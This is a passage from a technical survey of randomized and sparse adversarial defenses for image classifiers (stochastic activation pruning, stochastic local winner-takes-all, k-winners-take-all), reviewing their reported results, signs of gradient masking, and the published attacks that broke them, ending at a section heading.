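The input filters of 2018 used a fixed rule to select which coefficients to keep, so an attacker could predict the selection. Two other defenses select units inside the network, partly at random. Stochastic activation pruning, or SAP, keeps a random selection of each layer's units every time the network runs. Stochastic local winner-takes-all networks randomly draw one active unit from each small group, whereas a deterministic k-winners-take-all layer always keeps the largest values. Because these defenses are both sparse and random, it is hard to tell whether sparsity or randomness stops an attack, or whether the attack fails only because it lacks a useful gradient.

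### Stochastic activation pruning

Dhillon, Azizzadenesheli and colleagues (2018), in *Stochastic Activation Pruning for Robust Adversarial Defense*, treated the contest between attacker and defender as a game. In many games, a predictable player loses to an opponent who knows the move in advance, and does better by choosing moves at random with suitable odds. Stochastic activation pruning (SAP) applies this idea to an already trained network, without further training.

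Let $h_1, \dots, h_m$ be the activations of a layer with $m$ units. SAP gives each unit a probability in proportion to its size,

$$p_j = \frac{|h_j|}{\sum_k |h_k|},$$

and draws $r$ times with replacement. A unit survives if it comes up at least once, which happens with probability $q_j = 1-(1-p_j)^r$. SAP sets all the other units to zero and divides each survivor by its own $q_j$. The division makes up for the runs in which the unit is missing, so that its average output is still $h_j$.

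In a layer with activations 6, 3, 1 and 0 and $r = 4$ draws, the first three units have probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 on each draw, so they survive 97%, 76% and 34% of the time. When they survive, their activations are scaled up to 6.2, 3.9 and 2.9. The smallest active unit is usually dropped, but when it survives, its activation is almost three times its original size.

Dhillon and colleagues mostly used as many draws as the layer has units. They tested SAP on a 20-layer network for CIFAR-10 with an iterated sign-gradient attack, which averaged the gradients of 10 draws at every step. They also attacked SAP with images made for the same network without it. The budget is in brightness levels, so 4 corresponds to about 0.016 on the 0-to-1 scale:

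| Budget | Undefended network | SAP, gradient through SAP | SAP, gradient through undefended network |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 89.8% | 83.3% | 83.3% |
| 1 | 66.3% | 82.0% | 75.2% |
| 2 | 50.1% | 80.2% | 67.0% |
| 4 | 31.0% | 76.7% | 50.8% |

An attacker who ignored SAP did more damage than one who took it into account. Dhillon and colleagues attributed this to the computation and noise involved in attacking SAP directly, but it is also a sign of gradient masking. Direct attacks did require a lot of computation. One backward pass for 512 images took about 20 seconds on eight GPUs, so even a one-step attack with 1,000 draws took about six hours. In the one-step tests, more draws lowered SAP's accuracy further.

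The designers also tried other ways to make a network random or sparse. They added noise to the weights or activations, dropped units with equal probability, and pruned small weights with and without randomness. None of these matched SAP, and the designers left open the question of why.

### The first break and its correction

In 2018, Athalye and colleagues examined nine defenses, including SAP. They wrote that SAP's designers had tried only one-step attacks, although the published paper also contains the iterated attack above. The attack by Athalye's group averaged gradients over 10 random draws at each step. SAP divides by survival probabilities that can be close to zero, which made the gradients explode, so the group had to fix this numerical fault first. Accuracy on CIFAR-10 then fell to 9% at a budget of 0.015 and to 0% at 0.031. When they counted an attack as successful only if the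 network misclassified the image on all 10 draws, accuracy at 0.031 was still below 10%.

This result became the standard account of how SAP failed, but the attack had targeted a faulty copy of the defense. Two years later, Dhillon, the SAP paper's first author, and Carlini, one of the attackers, published a joint correction, *Erratum Concerning the Obfuscated Gradients Attack on Stochastic Activation Pruning* (2020). They explain that SAP averages its output over several runs of the network, while Carlini's re-implementation used a single run, which is noisier and less accurate. To get back to the published clean accuracy of about 83%, Carlini had doubled the number of draws per layer, which left more units in place. In the four-unit example, this raises the smallest active unit's chance of survival from 34% to 57%.

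With the original number of draws and an average over 100 runs, the 2018 attack no longer worked. After more than 10,000 steps at a budget of 0.031, it produced the chosen wrong label for fewer than half the images. Dhillon and Carlini then checked for masking and found the same sign as in the 2018 table. When they gave SAP adversarial images made for the undefended network, it produced the chosen label 70% of the time.

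That suggested using BPDA. The repaired attack runs the real SAP network forward, with units missing, but computes the gradient as if no units had been dropped. It reduced accuracy to 0.1% at a budget of 0.031. So SAP is broken, but most citations credit a different attack. Dhillon and Carlini found the error only because both papers had released their code. They add that the need for an unusual setting should have raised suspicion earlier.

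### Why averaging failed and the undefended gradient worked

The erratum shows that attacking SAP with the undefended network's gradient works. It explains only briefly that SAP behaves much like the original network while making the optimization harder. The sampling rule suggests a more specific reason.

EOT gives the right gradient when the image has no influence on the odds of each draw, as with random resizing. In SAP the odds depend on the activations and therefore on the image. If draw $r$ has probability $p_r(x)$ and loss $L_r(x)$, the product rule gives

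$$\nabla \sum_r p_r(x) L_r(x) = \sum_r p_r(x)\, \nabla L_r(x) + \sum_r L_r(x)\, \nabla p_r(x).$$

Averaging gradients over draws estimates only the first sum, and more draws do not recover the second.

In SAP, the missing part of the derivative can be large. Each unit passes on its own activation on average, so the correct derivative of its average output is 1. But if the attacker's software holds the survivors fixed and differentiates the division by $q_j$ as well, the averaged derivatives in the four-unit example are 0.94, 0.62 and 0.24 for the three active units. In a large layer, a unit that rarely survives has an averaged derivative close to zero, because when it does survive, SAP rescales it to roughly the layer's average activation, however small it was before. The attacker's gradient therefore leaves out most of the effect of the many small activations, which may be large in total.

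Computing the gradient without SAP gives the correct derivative of 1 at every unit, with no sampling noise. The gradient is not exact for the whole network, because later layers are nonlinear and their average output differs from their output on the average input, but it was close enough here. Dhillon and Carlini caution that careless use of BPDA often makes an attack less effective.

The rescaling also weakens the argument that sparsity reduces interference. Each run of SAP removes some of the small terms that an attacker could add up, but SAP enlarges each surviving term to make up for the runs in which it is removed, so every term keeps its original size on average. The defended network averages over many runs, so its reading of a feature contains nearly the same interference as it would without SAP.

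### One random winner in each block

Stochastic local winner-takes-all (stochastic LWTA) networks are trained with the random choice from the start, so there is no original network without the defense. Panousis, Chatzis and colleagues (2021), in *Local Competition and Stochasticity for Adversarial Robustness in Deep Learning*, took the idea from neuroscience, where there is evidence that neurons with similar functions form groups and compete to be active. The same stimulus can produce different winners on different occasions.

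The network divides each layer into blocks of $U$ units. Every unit computes a weighted sum $h_u$ of the layer's inputs, without a ReLU. The network then draws a single winner for the block with probabilities

$$\pi_u = \frac{e^{h_u}}{\sum_{v=1}^{U} e^{h_v}}.$$

The winner passes on its value $h_u$ and the others pass on zero. If a block has two units with values 2 and 1, the first wins 73% of the time and the block outputs (2, 0). The rest of the time, the second wins and the block outputs (0, 1). Unlike SAP, the network does not rescale the winner's value.

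Most of the published results use blocks of two, so half the units are active at any time. A ReLU layer whose sums are negative as often as positive is equally sparse. Networks with blocks of four did worse, and one classified 51.0% of clean CIFAR-10 images correctly, compared with 87.2% for the same design with blocks of two.

Training needs a gradient, and a draw has none, because a small change in $h_u$ either leaves the winner alone or replaces it. During training the network therefore uses a continuous stand-in known as the Gumbel-softmax relaxation. It adds a random number $g_u$ to the logarithm of each unit's probability and computes

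$$\hat{\xi}_u = \frac{\exp\left((\log \pi_u + g_u)/\tau\right)}{\sum_v \exp\left((\log \pi_v + g_v)/\tau\right)},$$

where $g_u = -\log(-\log V_u)$ and $V_u$ is uniform between 0 and 1. With this particular noise, the unit with the largest total is an exact draw from the probabilities $\pi_u$. The temperature $\tau$ sets how sharply the formula favours it. In the block with values 2 and 1, suppose the random numbers are 0.2 and 0.9. At $\tau = 0.67$, the setting that Panousis and colleagues used for the sampling distribution, the units get weights of 0.61 and 0.39, a blend of the two. At $\tau = 0.1$ the weights are 0.95 and 0.05, almost a hard choice. After training, the network makes real draws.

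An extra term in the training loss penalizes unequal win probabilities among the units in a block. This keeps the same unit from winning every time, which preserves some of the randomness.

The first paper also makes the network's connections random. A switch determines whether a given input reaches a given block or, in convolutional layers, whether a whole block is in use. The prior on the switches is the Indian buffet process, which draws numbers $u_1, u_2, \dots$ between 0 and 1 and gives the switches of block $k$ a probability of $u_1 u_2 \cdots u_k$ of being on. The product shrinks with every factor, so the switches of later blocks are likely to be off unless training raises their probability. If the numbers average 0.9, the tenth block's switches have a 35% chance of being on. A block drops out of the network when all its switches are off. This is Bayesian pruning, except that the network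 draws the switches again on every run, so the pruned parts can change.

### The reported accuracies

The first paper trained small networks, some on clean images and some with adversarial training by the fast gradient sign method. The second, Panousis, Chatzis and Theodoridis (2021), in *Stochastic Local Winner-Takes-All Networks Enable Profound Adversarial Robustness*, trained WideResNet-34, a much larger architecture, with PGD adversarial training and without the random switches. The results under PGD on CIFAR-10, at a budget of 0.031, were:

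| Network and training | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under PGD |
|---|---|---|
| Small, ReLU, clean images | 86.4% | 7.0% |
| Small, LWTA with switches, clean images | 86.9% | 81.4% |
| Small, ReLU, adversarial training | 78.0% | 20.0% |
| Small, LWTA with switches, adversarial training | 83.0% | 82.5% |
| Wide, ReLU, adversarial training | 85.4% | 55.8% |
| Wide, LWTA, adversarial training | 92.3% | 84.3% |

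A small network trained without adversarial examples outperforms the adversarially trained wide ReLU network by more than 25 points. The adversarially trained small network loses only half a percentage point of accuracy under attack, so PGD found almost no successful adversarial examples.

The second paper also reports results on AutoAttack, a suite of four attacks by Croce and Hein that has become a standard test. The widest LWTA network kept 82.60% accuracy, and the narrowest, a tenth as wide, kept 74.71%. The best competing result in the comparison was 65.88%, from a network trained with additional images.

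Some of the first paper's figures cannot come from a single set of images. Its adversarially trained network classified 83% of clean CIFAR-10 images correctly, but 87% of images under Carlini and Wagner's attack. An attacker can always leave an image unchanged, so accuracy under attack should not exceed clean accuracy. The figures for this attack are all whole percentages, so the attack may have been run on only about 100 images.

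Panousis and colleagues tested the parts of the design separately on MNIST. Under PGD with a budget of 0.3, an ordinary ReLU network kept 8.2% accuracy, and blocks in which the largest unit always wins kept 30.2%. Adding random switches to those deterministic blocks raised accuracy to 89.0%. Random winners gave 90.0% without switches and 93.5% with them. Deterministic and random blocks are equally sparse, so most of the gain came from randomness. In a version with ten combined networks, deterministic blocks did worse than ReLU, at 30.3% against 38.2%.

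The designers regard this as evidence that random winners make a network robust, but one would also expect it if the randomness had mainly disrupted the attack. They plotted the output scores for one image during a PGD attack and found that the scores hardly changed, while a ReLU network's scores changed steadily. They concluded that the attacker was "completely obstructed from successfully exploiting gradient information", which is close to a definition of gradient masking.

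### Did the 2021 tests deal with the randomness?

The first paper does not say whether its attacks averaged gradients over random draws. Its networks average five runs to make a prediction, so an attack that differentiates that prediction would use five draws per step. The paper took its attacks and settings unchanged from a 2019 defense by Verma and Swami, which trains several classifiers and combines their outputs with an error-correcting code. Tramèr and colleagues broke that defense in 2020, reducing its accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 57% to under 5% at the same budget. They traced the original result to a numerically unstable calculation that spoiled the gradient. The LWTA networks may not have this fault, and some of them do not use the code at all. But the same attacks and settings had already failed to reveal the weakness of the defense they were designed to test.

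The second paper's evaluation was better. It used a single draw for each prediction and, besides the standard AutoAttack, ran a version that averages 20 gradients at every step. The averaging covered two of the suite's attacks, both variants of PGD that set the step size automatically. For the widest network, accuracy was 79.00% under the stronger of these two attacks, compared with 82.60% under the full suite without averaging, a drop that Panousis and colleagues call negligible. For the narrowest network, the full suite without averaging was stronger, reducing accuracy to 74.71%, compared with 76.15% with averaging. Counting an image as broken if any of these attacks succeeded could only lower the figures.

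The paper has no test with 50 or 500 draws, so its results don't show whether 20 were enough. As in SAP, the image also affects the probabilities, and averaging over hard draws leaves out that effect no matter how many draws are used. In the earlier block with values 2 and 1, suppose the next layer gives them weights of +1 and −1. If the first value rises slightly, the block's average contribution rises 1.32 times as fast, partly because the winner is larger and partly because the first unit wins more often. An attack that holds the winner fixed in each draw measures only the first effect, 0.73, and so misses nearly half of the true slope. The share missed could be larger or smaller in other blocks.

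One attack in AutoAttack needs no gradient. It makes random changes to an image and keeps those that appear to help. Against a network that picks its active units at random, a change may appear to help only because different units were active.

Sitawarin, Golan-Strieb and Wagner (2022), in *Demystifying the Adversarial Robustness of Random Transformation Defenses*, studied another kind of randomized defense, which applies a random series of transformations, such as blurring and rotation, to each image. On CIFAR-10, accuracy was 61.1% under AutoAttack with gradient averaging, 33.8% under a plain attack with averaging, and 29.9% under one with a better loss function and optimizer. On larger photographs, accuracy was 85.5% under AutoAttack and 6.3% under their best attack. These defenses randomize the input rather than the units, so the figures don't carry over to LWTA, but they show that high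 accuracy under AutoAttack with averaging is weak evidence that a random network is robust.

Sitawarin and colleagues found a related problem with adversarial training, which taught the random network little when the attack used to generate training examples was too weak. Something similar could have happened with LWTA. Adversarial training usually lowers clean accuracy, but the widest LWTA network reached 92.3% on clean images, about seven points more than its ReLU counterpart. Either the architecture avoids this loss of accuracy or its training examples were not very adversarial.

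The usual checks for gradient masking would not settle the matter either. *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security* (Popovic, Paudel and colleagues, 2022) argues that a network with injected noise can pass all five common tests and still appear robust because of a poor gradient.

Some of the benefit of randomness may be real. Däubener and Fischer (2022), in *How Sampling Impacts the Robustness of Stochastic Neural Networks*, point out that an attacker computes a perturbation from one set of random draws and the network classifies the result with another. For a linear classifier, a perturbation at an angle $\alpha$ to the best direction has to be $1/\cos\alpha$ times as long to change the label, or twice as long at 60 degrees. More draws during the attack reduce the angle but never eliminate it, because the attacker cannot know the network's next draw. The defender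 can average many draws and still benefit. In one of their tests on clothing images, a network kept 35.8% accuracy when it predicted from one draw and 36.5% when it averaged 100.

Unpredictable draws may give stochastic LWTA some real robustness, but they don't show how much. SAP also used unpredictable draws, and its accuracy fell to 0.1% once the attacker had a better gradient.

### No outside test of stochastic LWTA

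No independent re-evaluation of stochastic LWTA appears to have been published as of December 2026, so it would be wrong to call the defense broken. *Rethinking Bayesian Learning for Data Analysis* (2022), a review, repeats the AutoAttack results but labels them "Ours", so it is not an independent test. *AutoAdvExBench* (2025), a benchmark that tests whether language models can break published defenses, draws on 46 defense papers, which cover SAP and k-winners-take-all but not stochastic LWTA.

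The attack on SAP suggests that an outside test should first try BPDA, with a smooth function in place of each random draw. This function could be each unit's value multiplied by its probability of winning, or the relaxation that the designers already use in training. Either would account for how a perturbation changes the probabilities of winning. The attacker could also make adversarial images for a copy of the network in which the largest unit always wins, and see how many fool the random version. The corresponding test on SAP did not account for the randomness, yet it did more damage than the white-box attack that SAP's designers ran.

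## The k-winners-take-all activation: design and original evidence

The k-winners-take-all activation, or k-WTA, is deterministic. The same image always activates the same units, but a slightly different image can activate different ones, and the network's output jumps whenever that happens. Xiao and colleagues, who presented the defense at ICLR 2020, wanted these jumps to be so frequent that an attacker could not use the gradient. They claimed only to make adversarial examples hard to find, not to remove them.

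### The activation function

k-WTA takes the place of the ReLU. If a layer computes the values $y_1, \dots, y_N$, it passes on

$$\phi_k(y)_j = \begin{cases} y_j & \text{if } y_j \text{ is one of the } k \text{ largest values}, \\ 0 & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

If two values tie for the last place, k-WTA keeps the one with the lower index. In a layer with values 2.0, 0.7, 1.5, −0.3 and 0.9, a ReLU passes on the four positive values, while k-WTA with $k = 2$ passes on only 2.0 and 1.5. If the last unit then rises from 0.9 to 1.6, k-WTA sets the unit at 1.5 to zero, although its own input has not changed. A ReLU would still output 1.5 for that unit, because each unit's output depends only on its own value.

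The idea is several decades old. *Contour Enhancement, Short Term Memory, and Constancies in Reverberating Neural Networks* (Grossberg, 1973) modelled groups of nerve cells that excite themselves and inhibit their neighbours. Such groups can pick out the strongest of several inputs. *On the K-Winners-Take-All Network* (Majani, Erlanson and Abu-Mostafa, 1988) presented a network that finds the $K$ largest of $N$ numbers. These early networks output only a yes or no for each unit, whereas k-WTA passes on the winners' values.

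Layers differ in size, so Xiao and colleagues fix a share of winners instead of a number. The sparsity ratio $\gamma$ lies between 0 and 1, and a layer with $N$ outputs keeps

$$k = \lfloor \gamma N \rfloor$$

of them, rounding down. They use the same $\gamma$ in every layer, having found no clear gain from varying it.

A convolutional layer produces a grid of values for each of its channels. Xiao and colleagues got the best results by choosing winners from all the grids together rather than separately in each channel. A layer with 64 channels on a 32-by-32 grid has 65,536 values, of which $\gamma = 0.1$ keeps 6,553. All the values compete for these places, so a change in one corner of the image can switch off a unit that responds to the opposite corner.

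Networks with a $\gamma$ of 0.2 or less trained slowly because each image uses only a small part of the network, and different images use different parts. Xiao and colleagues addressed this by lowering $\gamma$ gradually. For a target of 0.1, they trained at 0.2 for 50 passes through the training data, then cut $\gamma$ by 0.005 after every two further passes, which added about 40 passes. Networks trained this way did better on both clean and attacked images than those trained at the target value from the start. Xiao and colleagues did not use the gradual schedule with adversarial training.

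### Why the output jumps

Suppose that unit $i$ is the weakest winner in a layer and unit $j$ the strongest loser. As the image changes smoothly, so do their values, until the two meet at some common value $y^*$ and swap places. Let $W_i$ and $W_j$ be the columns of weights through which the next layer receives the two units. Just before the swap, unit $i$ contributes $W_i y^*$ and unit $j$ nothing. Just after it, unit $j$ contributes $W_j y^*$ and unit $i$ nothing. The input to the next layer therefore jumps by

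$$(W_j - W_i)\, y^*.$$

If both units are at 3.0 when the second replaces the first, and a unit in the next layer gives them weights of 0.4 and −0.6, their contribution to that unit's sum drops abruptly from 1.2 to −1.8. ReLU networks are piecewise linear, like k-WTA networks, but they have no such jumps because a unit switches off only when its value reaches zero.

The size of the jump depends on $y^*$, the $k$-th largest value in the layer. With fewer winners, $y^*$ is higher and the jumps are larger, so Xiao and colleagues expected a smaller $\gamma$ to make attacks harder. A jump in an early layer also changes the values in later layers, where it can cause more swaps.

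Xiao and colleagues describe the gradient as "undefined", which is strictly true only at the jumps. Everywhere else, the image lies inside a linear piece with an ordinary gradient that attack software can compute. But that gradient describes only the current piece, and one step of PGD can land on another piece where the network's output is quite different. In plots of the ten class scores during a 100-step PGD attack, the scores of a k-WTA network jumped about, while those of a ReLU network changed smoothly. Plots of the loss around a test image similarly showed sharp spikes for k-WTA and a smooth surface for ReLU.

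### Are the jumps close enough together?

The jumps can disrupt an attack only if some lie within the perturbation budget. Xiao and colleagues prove that some do, under certain conditions, for a single layer with $l$ units and $m$ inputs. The layer's biases are zero, and its weights $W$ are drawn independently from a normal distribution, as they would be before training. $\mathcal{A}(Wx)$ denotes the set of winners on input $x$.

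Multiplying the whole input by a positive number multiplies every unit's value by the same number, which leaves the winners unchanged. The theorem therefore counts only the part of a change that is perpendicular to $x$. Any other input $x'$ is a rescaled copy of $x + d\,x_\perp$, where $x_\perp$ has length 1 and is perpendicular to $x$, and $d$ is the perpendicular distance. Theorem 1 states that if

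$$l \ge C\,\frac{m}{\gamma\beta}\,\log\frac{m}{\gamma\beta}$$

for a sufficiently large constant $C$, then with probability at least $1 - 2^{-m}$,

$$\mathcal{A}(Wx') \neq \mathcal{A}(Wx) \quad \text{for every } x' \text{ with } \frac{d^2}{\|x\|_2^2} \ge \beta.$$

The proof also requires $\gamma$ to be below 0.48 and excludes the unlikely case in which some weights are unusually large. In a wide enough layer, every change above a certain size, except a pure rescaling, alters the set of winners, and that minimum size shrinks as the layer gets wider.

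Real networks are far too narrow for the theorem to apply at the usual perturbation budget. A CIFAR-10 image has $m = 3{,}072$ colour values. If their root-mean-square is 0.5, a perturbation of 0.031 at every value gives a $\beta$ of at most $(0.031/0.5)^2$, or 0.0038. At $\gamma = 0.1$, the layer would need about 127 million units even if $C$ were only 1. The widest layers of a standard ResNet-18 for CIFAR-10 have 65,536 units. Training also changes the weights, so they are no longer random draws.

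The jumps are probably still dense. The theorem covers every possible direction at once, which is more than the defense needs, and a rougher argument also suggests dense jumps. If 65,536 values follow a bell curve and the activation keeps the top tenth, the smallest value kept typically exceeds the largest value dropped by about a ten-thousandth of a standard deviation. Almost any change to the image will reorder units that close together. But each swap replaces only one of the 6,553 winners, and the theorem gives no lower limit on how much the output then changes. Many small jumps could leave the broader slope of the loss intact, and an attacker who could measure that slope could still use it to choose how to change the image.

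### Why such a network can be trained

Training also relies on gradients, taken with respect to the weights instead of the image, and the winners change with the weights too. Xiao and colleagues explain why this does little harm with a second theorem, again for random weights. Take $n$ training inputs $x_1, \dots, x_n$, no two of which point in the same direction. Theorem 2 states that if the layer is wide enough, then with high probability

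$$\mathcal{A}(Wx_i) \cap \mathcal{A}(Wx_j) = \varnothing \quad \text{for all } i \neq j,$$

so that no two inputs share a single winner. The network can then learn each input almost independently. In fact, a single output unit can fit any set of target values $z_1, \dots, z_n$. For each input, pick one of its winners and set that unit's outgoing weight to $z_i$ divided by the unit's value. All the other weights can be zero.

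The formal theorem keeps $k$ fixed as the layer grows, so $\gamma$ shrinks toward zero. At $\gamma = 0.1$, each input uses a tenth of the units, so at most ten inputs can have sets of winners that share no units, far fewer than the 50,000 training images in CIFAR-10. Xiao and colleagues accept that in practice the sets of winners overlap.

Their other argument is more convincing. The training loss is a sum over many images, and a small change in the weights alters the winners for only a few of them, so jumps in the loss for individual images barely affect the total. When they plotted the loss against the weights during training, it changed smoothly. An attacker who follows the gradient for one image does not get this averaging automatically.

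### Results on CIFAR-10 and SVHN

Xiao and colleagues replaced every ReLU in a ResNet-18 with k-WTA and left the rest of the network alone. They tested on CIFAR-10 at a budget of 0.031 and on SVHN, a set of house-number photographs, at 0.047. The white-box attacks were PGD with 40 steps of 0.003 from a random start, a version of PGD with momentum, Carlini and Wagner's attack, and DeepFool, which repeatedly moves the image toward the nearest decision boundary of a linear approximation to the network. They also used one transfer attack. The table gives accuracy under whichever attack did the most damage overall:

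| Training | Activation | CIFAR-10, clean | CIFAR-10, attacked | SVHN, clean | SVHN, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural | ReLU | 92.9% | 0.0% | 95.1% | 0.0% |
| Natural | k-WTA, γ = 0.2 | 91.7% | 3.9% | 93.8% | 4.3% |
| Natural | k-WTA, γ = 0.1 | 89.3% | 13.1% | 92.6% | 10.2% |
| Adversarial | ReLU | 83.5% | 43.6% | 84.2% | 42.7% |
| Adversarial | k-WTA, γ = 0.2 | 81.4% | 47.4% | 82.4% | 52.3% |
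| Adversarial | k-WTA, γ = 0.1 | 78.9% | 50.7% | 79.9% | 56.9% |

(For naturally trained k-WTA at $\gamma = 0.2$ on CIFAR-10, the paper's summary column has 4.2%, but its momentum attack left 3.9%.)

With adversarial training, k-WTA at $\gamma = 0.1$ raised accuracy under attack by about seven points on CIFAR-10 and 14 on SVHN, and lowered accuracy on clean images by between four and five points. The gains were similar with two other forms of adversarial training. With TRADES, which penalises differences between a network's predictions on clean and attacked images, accuracy under attack on CIFAR-10 rose from 49.8% to 55.0%. k-WTA also helped in the two other architectures that Xiao and colleagues tried.

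Without adversarial training, k-WTA keeps only 13.1% accuracy under attack, less than a third of what an adversarially trained ReLU network keeps. An earlier version of the paper, *Resisting Adversarial Attacks by k-Winners-Take-All* (Xiao, Zhong and Zheng, 2019), claimed that k-WTA alone was comparable to adversarial training under mild perturbations. That was roughly right at a budget of one brightness level out of 256, where a wide k-WTA network reached 74.6% and its adversarially trained ReLU counterpart 80.0%. At eight levels, or 0.031, the figures were 22.5% and 43.1%. The published abstract no longer includes the claim.

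As Xiao and colleagues reduced $\gamma$ from 0.2 to about 0.1, accuracy under attack rose and clean accuracy changed little. Below about 0.1, both fell steeply. They attribute the rise to larger jumps and use Theorem 1 to explain the fall, since a smaller $\gamma$ at the same width means fewer jumps and therefore more usable gradient. Accuracy probably also fell for the simpler reason that a network with too few active units classifies clean images badly and cannot do better on attacked ones.

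Sparsity alone does not account for the gains, because equally sparse networks can differ in robustness. Xiao and colleagues also tested local winner-takes-all, but chose the winners deterministically, whereas Panousis and colleagues drew them at random. With 10% of units active in both designs and no adversarial training, the local version kept 3.7% accuracy under attack on CIFAR-10, compared with 13.1% for k-WTA. With adversarial training, the figures were 46.6% and 50.7%. The local version was also about seven points less accurate on clean images, which complicates the comparison.

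### Signs of masking in the original figures

The white-box attacks' results varied much more on k-WTA than on ReLU networks. On the adversarially trained ReLU network for CIFAR-10, PGD left 46.3% accuracy, Carlini and Wagner's attack 43.6% and DeepFool 46.8%. On the k-WTA network at $\gamma = 0.1$, the same three attacks left 51.4%, 64.4% and 70.4%. The most extreme case was on naturally trained SVHN networks, where DeepFool left 2.5% accuracy with ReLU and 88.7% with k-WTA. PGD reduced the same k-WTA network to 10.2%, so DeepFool missed many adversarial examples.

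This is what one would expect if k-WTA works as intended. DeepFool relies on a linear approximation that holds only within one small piece of the network's function, while PGD takes many fixed-size steps and can cross the jumps by chance. The 50.7% is therefore only as reliable as PGD and its momentum variant, and if jumps can disable two of the four attacks, they may well have weakened these two.

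One result does not depend on gradients, so gradient masking cannot explain it. Xiao and colleagues added random noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 to the test images. With natural training, accuracy fell from 92.9% to 27.0% for the ReLU network, but only from 89.3% to 50.9% for k-WTA at $\gamma = 0.1$. They suggest that the jumps act like input noise during training and so get the network used to it. But random noise is a far weaker test than a chosen perturbation, and adversarial training helped more, bringing accuracy under noise to 73.9% for ReLU networks and 69.8% for k-WTA.

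### Transfer attacks as the black-box test

A network that only hides its gradient should be vulnerable to adversarial images made on another network. Xiao and colleagues mainly tested this by running PGD on a VGG19, an older image classifier, and feeding the resulting images to each of their networks. Without adversarial training, accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 18.9% with the ReLU and 62.6% with k-WTA at $\gamma = 0.1$. With adversarial training it was 71.0% and 73.4%, and on SVHN k-WTA was slightly less accurate than the ReLU. Xiao and colleagues acknowledge that k-WTA is not always much better under black-box attacks, but argue that the white-box results matter more because white-box attacks did more damage.

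They also trained a separate copy of each network and used it as the source, which they call the strongest black-box attack. It was the strongest against the ReLU networks and against adversarially trained k-WTA, but not against naturally trained k-WTA. Accuracy on the naturally trained CIFAR-10 networks, by source, was:

| Network under attack | Images made on a ReLU network | Images made on a k-WTA network |
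|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 4.8% | 75.5% |
| k-WTA, γ = 0.1 | 61.2% | 71.2% |

Without adversarial training, images made on a k-WTA network transferred badly, even to another k-WTA network. Xiao and colleagues conclude that the two kinds of network have largely separate adversarial examples, but that would not explain the poor transfer between k-WTA networks. PGD on k-WTA may find images that depend on where that particular network's jumps fall. If so, a k-WTA copy is a poor source of adversarial examples, an attacker would do better with a smooth source, and 61.2% is the more informative of the two figures.

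*Beware the Black-Box* (2020), a study of black-box attacks on recent defenses, describes the original transfer test as weak and non-adaptive. In its own black-box attack, the attacker has the full training set and can query the defended network. The 2019 version of the k-WTA paper did include one query-based attack, Boundary Attack++, which uses only the predicted label. Under this attack, accuracy was 19.7% for a naturally trained ReLU network and 66.2% for k-WTA at $\gamma = 0.08$. Because the attack doesn't need the network's gradient, this is better evidence for k-WTA than the transfer results. However, the attack was limited to 1,000 evaluations per image, and jumps in the network's output can also misdirect a search based on labels. The same version also tried 1,000 samples of random noise within the budget on each image and found no adversarial examples. It found none for the ordinary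 ReLU network either, which PGD breaks completely, so this test could not show whether a network was robust.

Athalye and colleagues had listed a black-box attack that beats a white-box one as a warning sign. In the published paper, Xiao and colleagues report that they did not observe this with k-WTA. In the 2019 version, however, an adversarially trained DenseNet with $\gamma = 0.09$ kept 66.2% accuracy under PGD but only 58.3% under a transfer attack, which Xiao and colleagues noted as an exception. The two reports are compatible because the published tests used newly trained networks and twice as many PGD steps, but the earlier result shows that PGD had overestimated the robustness of at least one k-WTA network by about eight points.

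### Why the designers expected BPDA to fail

Xiao and colleagues knew that BPDA had broken earlier defenses that relied on masking. They argued that no smooth function could approximate a k-WTA network, because a slight change in the winners of an early layer can completely rearrange the winners of later ones. A small approximation error in the first layer would therefore become large by the last. In the 2019 version, they called a smooth approximation "extremely hard, if not impossible" and concluded that k-WTA prevents BPDA attacks. In the published paper, they say only that they are not aware of such an approximation.

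The argument shows why a smooth function cannot reproduce the network's output, but BPDA does not require that. The forward pass still uses the real winners in every layer, so errors in the stand-in do not build up there, and the backward pass only has to supply a direction that tends to raise the loss. Dhillon and Carlini got a good enough direction against SAP from a network with no units dropped, although its activations differed from the defended network's on every run. Xiao and colleagues do not report trying any stand-in, even an obvious one such as a ReLU on the backward pass. An attacker can also find a direction without BPDA, as Tramèr and colleagues later did when they broke k-WTA by averaging to get a better gradient estimate.

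## How the k-winners-take-all defense was broken

Tramèr and colleagues made k-WTA the first of their thirteen case studies. Athalye and colleagues had argued that hiding the gradient was a fundamental flaw in a defense, and this was the common view. k-WTA hid the gradient on purpose and still seemed to help. The attackers used the code released by Xiao and colleagues to test two ResNet-18 networks for CIFAR-10, one trained on clean images and one adversarially. Both used a sparsity ratio of 0.1, the setting with the best published results.

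### What the original tests left out

The original evaluation assumed that an attack with access to the gradient is always stronger than one without it. Tramèr and colleagues give a simple counterexample, an undefended network with a final step that rounds its output scores very finely. The rounded scores are flat almost everywhere, so the gradient is zero and gives PGD no direction to move in. But an attacker can still compare two images just far enough apart for their rounded scores to differ, and see which is closer to being misclassified.

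Such an attack is score-based if it uses the network's class scores, and decision-based if it uses only the predicted label. The published evaluation of k-WTA included neither type, which Tramèr's group considered the evaluation's biggest gap.

It relied on transfer attacks instead. These work well only if the source network closely resembles the target, and two networks with the same architecture can differ a lot internally if they start training from different random weights. According to Tramèr's group, even the best transfer attacks usually succeed less than half the time, so they cannot refute a claim of about 50% robust accuracy or less, such as the main k-WTA claim of 50.7%.

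The white-box tests had gaps too. They ran for only 20 to 40 steps and used no restarts, though restarts can often lower accuracy by ten points or more. Two of the attacks, DeepFool and Carlini and Wagner's, minimize the $\ell_2$ size of the change, although the claim concerned an $\ell_\infty$ budget. The paper also did not plot accuracy against budget. Such a plot makes masking easier to spot because accuracy should fall to zero as the budget grows.

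### Four hundred steps on a jagged loss

The attackers first ran PGD for 400 steps instead of 40, at a budget of 8/255, or 0.031. This did not solve the problem. The loss fluctuated strongly throughout the attack without reliably moving in their favour, and PGD seemed to find adversarial examples by chance.

They then moved a clean image along a random direction and plotted how far the correct class's score was ahead of the next highest. Although they changed the input by at most 0.1%, the lead jumped repeatedly, staying roughly constant between jumps. These plateaus explained why PGD had failed and gave a reason to measure the loss over a wider area.

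Tramèr and colleagues also suspected that the jumps could make the network less robust than an ordinary one. If the scores fluctuate this much, some jumps may cause wrong answers at points where a smooth network would be confident and correct.

### Two units and one winner

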